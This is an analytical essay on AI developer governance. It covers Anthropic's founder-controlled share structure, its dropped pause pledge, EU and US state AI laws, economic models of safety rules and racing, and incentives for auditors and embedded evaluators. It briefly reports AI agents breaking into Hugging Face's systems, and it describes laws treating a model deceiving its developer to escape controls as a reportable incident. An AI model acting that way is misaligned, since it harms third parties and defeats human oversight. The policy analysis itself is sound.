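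The manager's own preferences can affect effort more than either threat. Suppose a founder's conscience adds 30 to *L*. He chooses an effort of 0.4 with impatient investors. Without them, he would choose 0.44 if fear of dismissal makes up 6 of his *L*. The shield protects safety here mainly by keeping him in his job, because effort would drop from 0.4 to 0.1 if shareholders could replace him with a manager who had no such conscience. The same shield would do as much damage if it stopped shareholders from replacing a reckless founder with a careful one.

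The founders' personal wealth is only a rough guide to what they want. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options, which is about 1.4% of the company each and a tenth in total. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each holding would be worth roughly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

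A founder who gives away most of his shares has less personal motive to chase profit, and he can give up 98% of them without losing his say over the controlling vote. He would also bear little of the financial loss if the company failed. The founders who made these pledges still have a reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means more money for the causes they support.

Anthropic says it has already given up revenue for the sake of its mission. In its filing, it cites its decision not to build image and video generators so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These examples only weakly support the case for independent founders. Focusing scarce computing power on one kind of product may simply be good business, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the founders'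 special share existed, so investors' ordinary voting rights evidently did not prevent it.

Anthropic also warned buyers of its shares that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later, but companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors. thezvi thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably to look like a normal company.

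Other founder-controlled companies show why outside shareholders can be useful. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and for years the company resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns of this kind. The activists might have proposed the wrong remedies, but these investors were asking for more safety, and Zuckerberg's control protected managers who refused. SpaceX, which also runs the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed its shares. Anthropic divides the founders' power among seven people and also has a trust, so one founder's bad judgement should do less damage there, but its public shareholders are no more able than Meta's to force a change.

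Founder control has not obviously hurt investors in other companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed in America since 1980. Over three years, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable companies. Stronger companies may find it easier to get investors to accept weak voting rights, which could explain the difference. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, which can be excellent at a company that harms other people.

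### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will match its safeguards to the dangers of its models. The policy used to commit the company to pausing development if the safeguards were not good enough, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

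This condition fits Anthropic's argument, made since at least 2023, that it needs to build leading models to do useful safety research and can influence other developers only if it remains a serious competitor. A company that stops alone may lose both the research and the influence, and leave the most advanced work to less careful rivals. thezvi finds a similar position in the listing documents: Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

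The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgements that it is more careful than its rivals and that its presence at the frontier makes them safer. Its founders have strong reasons to believe both. The condition may also rarely be met. According to thezvi, Anthropic fell behind OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and had the best model again by the time of its filing in October. If the lead can change within a few months, a company will seldom be far enough ahead to feel safe stopping.

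A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, because managers are then most tempted to continue. The new condition releases Anthropic from the promise in those circumstances. The company can still choose to pause, and it halted some of its riskier training for a time later in 2026, but outsiders have less reason to count on a pause.

The trust could in principle have resisted the change. When the new policy took effect, the trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board for 15 months, by AI Lab Watch's reading, but Anthropic did not announce such a majority until seven weeks later. Liddell had joined the board only 11 days before the policy took effect. These dates suggest that the trust had not put itself in the best position to oppose the rewrite, though they don't show whether the trustees approved of it, opposed it or had much say in it. A more active trust might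 still have agreed with the founders, since it has the same purpose as the company and the argument about rivals applies to both.

This decision fits neither view of shielding well. Investors had more formal power in February than they have had since the listing, so a supporter of shielding could blame them for the change. But Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competitors. A founder who sincerely believes that a pause would help a more careless rival will reject it however many votes he has. Shielding him from investors leaves him under the same competitive pressure, with fewer people who could overrule him if he misjudges it.

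### Pressure that does not need votes

The Harvard Law Review note on "superstakeholders" (2025) warns of "amoral drift", a gradual shift towards profit in a company whose charter sets a different purpose. Its concerns include large business partners as well as employees who own shares.

Anthropic's partners have no votes, but their contracts commit it to large payments. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has agreed to pay for around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of these agreements. The total includes $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which it owes "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over ten years, the total is $45 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion over the 12 months to September 2026.

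These commitments work much like debt. Anthropic has to pay them whether or not it releases its next model, and a long delay would leave it with less money to do so. In June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would cover almost three years of these bills even if it sold nothing, and it could keep selling its old models while it held back new ones. Anthropic can therefore afford to be cautious in the short run, but a delay of several years would be harder to afford under any share structure.

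Staff are the harder case, because Anthropic has given them a formal role. Employees with valuable shares may dislike a costly pause, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees could side with the founders against the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign. The rule that ties their votes to charitable pledges is a sensible partial remedy, because it gives the most influence to employees who will keep less of the profit. But it does not make them independent of the founders, who are also their employers.

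## What can governments make AI developers do, and how do developers respond?

A share structure that protects managers from investors does not protect them from governments. The European Commission can now make an AI developer withdraw a model, while the American states with AI safety laws mostly require disclosure. Developers may respond to such rules by leaving safety work to their customers. They may also lose ground to a less careful rival that the rules do not cover. Governments can also press developers to be less cautious, as the US Defense Department did in a dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

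### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, if they offer them in the EU. It applies to American companies as well as European ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, has had these powers over them:

- It can demand documents and other information (Article 91).
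- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code (Article 92).
- It can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can "request" that a provider act, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. The maximum fine for Anthropic, which has yearly revenue of about $35 billion, would be about $1 billion. Withdrawing a model from the European market could cost even more, because the company would lose sales there until it fixed the problem.

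The Commission can evaluate a model only if the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if it is investigating a "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to such risks. Before the Commission asks for measures, it can open talks in which the provider may offer binding commitments. A provider that expects the Commission to withdraw its model therefore has a reason to offer commitments first, so the power to withdraw a model may matter even if the Commission rarely uses it.

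The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, although the provider of a very large model must notify the Commission that the model has reached the threshold for systemic risk. Withdrawing the model later would not recall downloaded copies or stop an American developer from using it internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the release example, the Commission's powers mostly raise *F*, the penalty, and do much less to block a hazardous model in advance.

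Managers also have to guess how readily the Commission will use its strongest powers, because it has had them for only a few months.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state.

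| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
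| Power to stop a release | None | None |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's in most cases and its penalties for repeat offenders are higher, but both states' fines are much smaller than the EU's. A developer with annual revenue of $35 billion takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes. New York's final law is much closer to California's than the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

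Fines this small may not persuade a developer to report bad news. Suppose reporting an incident would cost it $100 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine would be cheaper than reporting, even if the state was certain to find out. With a maximum fine of $1 billion, reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery was above 10%. Developers have other reasons to be honest, though. Customers may punish a cover-up more than the incident itself, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

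SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If nobody was hurt, an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count only as this kind of deception. However, developers must also give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and the EU's power to withdraw products does not replace these summaries.

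Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

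Many companies adapt a general-purpose model instead of building their own. A medical software company might turn one into a tool for screening patients. A government could put safety requirements on the original developer, on the company that adapts the model, or on both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on the adapting company alone can make the final product less safe.

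The model has one developer and one specialist. The government first announces a minimum level of safety, and the two companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then does some safety work, the specialist adds more, and they sell the product. Customers pay more for a safer product.

Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Each additional point costs a company more than the last, and *x* points cost *x²/100* million dollars in total. Without any rule, each company does 25 points, because the next point would cost it more than the half million it would get back. The product has 50 points of safety, and each company makes $18.75 million.

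Now suppose the government requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 40 points. The product already has 50, but the developer can now do no safety work and leave all 40 points to the specialist. The developer's share of the revenue falls from $25 million to $20 million, but it saves the $6.25 million it was spending on safety. The specialist still makes $4 million, so it stays in the market, and the product ends up with 40 points instead of 50.

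The table applies the same model to other rules.

| Minimum safety | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist: 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Specialist: 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Developer: 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Developer: 50, specialist: 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

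A requirement of 30 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it would save by stopping its safety work. A requirement between 37.5 and 50 backfires and makes the product less safe. Above 50, a rule on the specialist makes the product safer, but the developer does just enough safety work to keep the specialist in business. The range that backfires is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. It runs from about 30 to 50 if the developer keeps 80%, but only from 45 to 50 if it keeps 20%.

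The last row shows why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Both companies earn more than they would without any rule, but a promise alone would not achieve this. Once the developer had done its 50 points, the specialist would do only 25 of the 50 it promised and make $31.25 million. That would leave the developer with $12.5 million, so it would not do the work at all. A rule on both companies stops the specialist from breaking its promise.

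Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it and costs rise in roughly this way. The reduction may be small. In their worked example, where the companies also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. The result depends on customers paying for safety, so it has little bearing on catastrophes whose victims are not customers.

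SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the developers of large models, so they are unlikely to backfire in this way. The risk would be higher if a state regulated only chatbots in hospitals or schools.

### Is it better to check the developer or its customers?

Weak rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model, probably because of how the provider gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a fixed share of the revenue and bears none of the specialist's costs, so it can pass safety work to the specialist at no cost to itself. Tsoy's provider does its safety work before bargaining with customers over fees, so it would earn less if it stopped doing that work.

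The provider still does too little safety work, because it gets only part of what it saves the agencies. Suppose 40 travel agencies use the provider's model as a chatbot, and they and the provider can all buy safety training data at $1 per example. Each agency wants a chatbot as safe as 30 of its own examples would make it. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one agency, so 100 of them are worth 10 of the agency's own, and 400 are worth 20. Each agency then buys enough of its own examples to make up the difference.

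If bargaining gives the provider half of what it saves the agencies, it buys 100 examples. These save the agencies $400, so the provider gets $200 and keeps $100 after costs. Buying 400 examples would save the agencies $800, but the provider's $400 share would only cover its costs. The agencies would be willing to pay for the extra examples as a group, but each one bargains separately.

A government can audit the provider or check the agencies' finished chatbots, with different results.

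| Rule | Provider's examples | Each agency's examples | Final safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 30 | $900 |
| Provider must buy 400 | 400 | 10 | 30 | $800 |
| Provider must buy 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Chatbots must reach 40 | 100 | 30 | 40 | $1,300 |
| Provider must buy 400 and chatbots must reach 40 | 400 | 20 | 40 | $1,200 |

A moderate audit of the provider saves the industry $100, but the agencies then do less, so the chatbots are no safer. An audit raises final safety only if it requires more than the agencies would have done themselves, and a requirement that strict may cost the provider more than it can recover in fees. Checking the chatbots raises safety directly. In this example, it costs less than relying on the provider alone, and combining the two costs least.

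These comparisons assume that the government can enforce every rule perfectly. In practice, checking 40 agencies would be much harder than checking one provider, and some agencies might stop using AI if the rules became too expensive. Tsoy also considers larger fines for accidents, which encourage safety work but lower profits, and subsidies for safety work, which increase both safety work and profits but cost public money.

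Neither model covers disasters, but one company's safety work may also replace another's when the aim is to prevent them. If a developer knew that every large customer had to run its own security tests, the developer might put less effort into testing.

### When only one developer has to hold back

A rule can have a very different effect when it binds a single developer than when it binds the whole industry. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, from quevivasbien's blog series, gives a simple example. Two developers can each act safely or take a risk that triples their payoff. Each risky choice has a one in two chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives their average payoffs if a rule makes one, both or neither act safely.

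| Who must act safely | First developer's payoff | Second developer's payoff | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Only the first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Both developers would be better off if both acted safely, but each does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does. A rule that binds both solves the problem. A rule that binds only the first developer reduces risk by a third as much, cuts that developer's payoff by a third, and doubles its rival's. A manager could therefore sincerely support a law for the whole industry while fighting an order that applies only to his own company.

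In this example, restraining one developer still makes everyone safer, because each developer's choice adds its own danger. But restraint can increase the overall risk if the danger comes mostly from whichever developer wins the market. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won, a careless one would have a 40% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 25%. A government then makes the careful developer do more testing, which cuts its risk to 5% but also slows it down, so its chance of winning falls to 20%. The overall risk rises to 33%. The extra testing reduces the overall risk only if the careful developer keeps at least a 43% chance of winning.

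Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this trade-off in more detail. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster costs everybody the prize. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s = A·X^α·p^(−θ)*,

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is the performance of its model. The exponent *α* measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. A further number, *β*, measures how quickly performance improves with computing power.

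Doubling the computing power a developer uses for both multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by *2^(α − θβ)*. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, the odds fall by about 29% if *θ* is 2 and rise by about 41% if *θ* is zero. A tax on every developer's computing power therefore improves safety if *θ* is 2 and harms it if *θ* is zero. Nobody knows which case describes advanced AI, although the first seems more likely if safety gets much harder as models become more capable.

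Helping one developer has less obvious effects. With enough cheap computing power, a developer can get so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, and it can then put effort into safety without risking its lead. A small subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer can do harm, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. Subsidising the less careful developer can be better, because that developer feels less pressure to rush and its careful rival gives up less safety to compete. These findings come from solving many versions of the model by computer, not from a mathematical proof. They also assume a prize of fixed size, so the only benefit of better performance is a higher chance of winning it.

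A government that singles out one developer therefore needs to know how that developer's rivals will react. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about countries competing over risky technology, finds that a country that is behind and not very capable will use the technology before it is safe only if it catches up with the leader. Slowing only the leader could help such a country catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race took less care when they were behind. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the race was short. Participants risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment could not test whether they would endanger other people to catch up.

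Laws that make developers publish more information can also affect this race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In a draft of the article, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. According to Jensen and colleagues, openness usually reduces risk overall, except in very intense races where cutting safety almost guarantees victory. Reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act could therefore make a close race more dangerous if they revealed how capable each developer's models were. Reports about safety incidents seem less likely to do this.

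### Why a rule for everyone may still fall short

Even a rule that binds every developer may leave them free to race in other ways. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that are approaching AI able to outperform human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the main example, they use half, reach that level in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their combined expected payoff would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

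A common rule slows the laboratories so much because it changes what they gain from delay. Each extra month lets safety researchers learn more before models become more dangerous, which lowers the total risk, measured as the sum of the monthly dangers. For the industry as a whole, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this risk by more than 0.25 percentage points, the reduction needed to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A single laboratory racing against two others needs a reduction of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which triples the 0.25 to 0.75, and the fear of losing customers to a rival adds the other 7.5.

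If one laboratory adopted the slow pace and the other two kept their pace, the chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 61%. In Gan's model, the other two slow down somewhat when one laboratory slows this much, so the risk falls further, but a common rule would still reduce it much more. With other assumptions about the prize, the others would speed up if one laboratory slowed down a little.

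Gan also tests a rule that makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The laboratories respond by raising the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for serving customers. The chance of a catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster capability work partly offsets the extra safety work. A common speed limit that delayed the laboratories by no more than a year would do slightly better, with a risk of 47%. A regulator that checked only safety budgets would greatly overestimate the effect of the spending rule.

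The laws in Europe, California and New York do not limit how fast developers improve their models, and neither does the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. In Gan's model, such rules can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race.

The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The result also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger. And Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. Because of them, a rule for every American developer could become another case of restraining only some competitors.

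The EU gets around part of this problem by regulating any company that sells there, wherever it is based. But a developer can leave the European market if complying costs more than it earns there, and the rules don't reach foreign military projects, which have no European customers.

### When the government wants fewer limits

Governments also buy AI, and as customers they may want a developer to remove its safeguards. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop these limits.

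The department argued that laws and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. It was understandably worried about depending on a supplier that might object during a crisis. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered pieces of legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

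On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the armed forces to sabotage or spying. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the same day and said it contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and their first rulings differed. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Together, the rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies but left it shut out of defence contracts.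 Neither was a final decision on whether the designations were lawful.

The contract was worth at most about 0.6% of a year's revenue to Anthropic. The designation was a much stronger threat, because it could also drive away companies that supply the armed forces. As an invented example, suppose a developer would give up to $1 billion to keep its limits. It would accept losing a $200 million contract over them. But if it also faced a 25% chance of a designation that would cost it $5 billion, its expected loss would be $1.45 billion and it would give in. If the courts were likely to block half of such designations, the expected loss would fall to about $0.8 billion and the developer would keep its limits.

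OpenAI's agreement shows the problem with restraint by a single company. When one supplier refuses a use, the government can look for another, so the first supplier loses business and may not prevent the use. A law that banned these uses for every supplier, or bound the department itself, would remove the advantage of switching suppliers. If OpenAI's limits really are similar to Anthropic's, the department may have gained less by switching than the dispute suggested.

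The dispute also complicates the case for giving governments more power over developers. Officials who could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model may later want the company to remove a safeguard. A narrow power, such as one to halt sales after a specific kind of incident, is harder to misuse than a general power to punish a supplier. Courts can provide some protection against misuse, but a developer can also use them to delay a justified safety order.

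## Does it matter who pays the evaluators and auditors?

Boards, investors and governments need to know what is happening inside a developer, and evaluators and auditors provide much of that information. But they usually cannot stop a release, and some earn money from the companies they examine. The best evidence on both problems comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India. When factories no longer chose and paid their auditors, the auditors became much more honest. The dirtiest factories then polluted less, probably because they feared what the regulator would do with honest reports.

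### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. But before the trial, a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements they reported.

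Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of these at random and made four changes there, which lasted through 2009 and 2010:

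- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the factory paid nothing.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

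The table shows how many readings out of 100 were over the legal limit near the end of the trial. The figures are approximate because they come from the study's statistical estimates.

| | Over the limit when the engineers measured | Over the limit in the auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their auditor | 44 | 15 |
| Factories in the new system | 38 | 33 |

Auditors hid about two thirds of the violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

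Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest factories. The fall is partly due to a few extreme readings, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

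The regulator's habits probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when the factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was more than ten times over. An honest report was therefore a much greater threat to a very dirty factory than to one slightly over the limit. The auditors could not close factories themselves, and their honesty seems to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act.

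The trial cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport. And if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still gain from being known as lenient. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

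Similar problems appear in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

Suppose the committee in the release example would catch half of all hazardous models if its evaluators told it everything. If dishonest evaluators hid two thirds of the hazards, the committee would catch only a sixth of hazardous models. The manager's effort would fall from 0.4 to about 0.27, and the chance of a hazardous release would rise from 30% to 61%. If they instead hid one in seven hazards, his effort would be about 0.37 and the chance of a hazardous release would be 36%.

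Gujarat's methods would be harder to use on AI, mainly because AI evaluations are harder to check than chimney readings, which a second engineer can repeat in the same way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, who says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one may be dishonest, or they may have tested different things. An accuracy bonus would then reward evaluators for agreeing with the checker, who could be wrong. But random assignment and payment from a common fund don't require an agreed measure of danger, so a government could adopt those first.

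### Why a bounty for catching violations can fail

In Gujarat, the researchers set the auditors' pay and decided where each one worked. Some people would rather let private regulators compete to oversee AI developers, hoping they would invent better tests than a government agency could. Clark and Hadfield proposed such a "regulatory market" in 2019. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one to show that it met the targets.

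*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators. A regulator can be careful, which costs it 1 for better staff and tools, or lax, which costs nothing. A careful regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. The companies are racing to develop AI, and skipping safety makes them faster. They can see how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to skip safety. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.

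In the most important case, companies behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a lax one. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns in this case if the government's payment is 1.2.

| What the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| A fee that the regulator loses if it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

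A flat fee fails because the government cannot tell careful regulators from lax ones, and being lax is cheaper. A bounty also fails, even though the government pays only for results. A careful regulator deters its companies from unsafe behavior, so it has nobody to catch and never recovers its costs. Regulators learn to be lax, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues call the third arrangement a "vigilant" incentive. It pays the regulator for keeping companies safe, even when there is no misconduct to catch. A lax regulator loses the fee because its companies misbehave and it fails to catch them. The fee only has to be larger than the extra cost of being careful.

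Even this arrangement sometimes fails. In the simulations, which have 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, some companies stay safe for a while whatever their regulator does. Regulators then relax, and unsafe behaviour can return. A larger fee makes more regulators careful, but it can also make them slow companies down when the risk is small and the benefit of speed is large. A government regulator with the same detection rate would deter more unsafe behaviour but also interfere unnecessarily more often. Unnecessary interference matters less if the public would bear most of the harm from an accident.

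These results are theoretical, and the model's assumptions fit frontier AI only roughly. There are about a dozen leading developers, and they probably plan ahead more than the companies in the model, which just copy one another. The biggest assumption is that the government can find out which unsafe companies a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the government to have strong monitoring of its own. The work in Gujarat needed similar monitoring, which came from repeat readings by engineers who did not depend on the factories or the auditors.

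The warning about bounties also applies to reputation. Bova and colleagues point out that if a regulator gains trust each time it exposes a company, and that trust brings it more work, it is in effect earning a bounty. An evaluator whose donors notice only alarming reports would be in a similar position, because it would struggle to raise money for confirming, year after year, that a developer's safeguards worked.

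### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave the first details in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it cannot safely publish everything relevant to the risks. Its first partner with this level of access is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

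Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, as Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes. They may not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

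| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact some material |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review. This is a sensible way to start with an unfamiliar partner, but a first-tier report deserves less trust than one of METR's, because Anthropic could have kept a more critical report private.

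The announced terms do not let any evaluator stop a release or a training run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access may be similar, but METR, unlike a bank inspector, does not work for an authority that can restrict or close the company being inspected.

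The companies did not offer these publishing rights at first. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve full reports.

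### Does it help if nobody can act on the findings?

Two publications from November 2026 show what METR can do with extensive access but no power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

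The other publication estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

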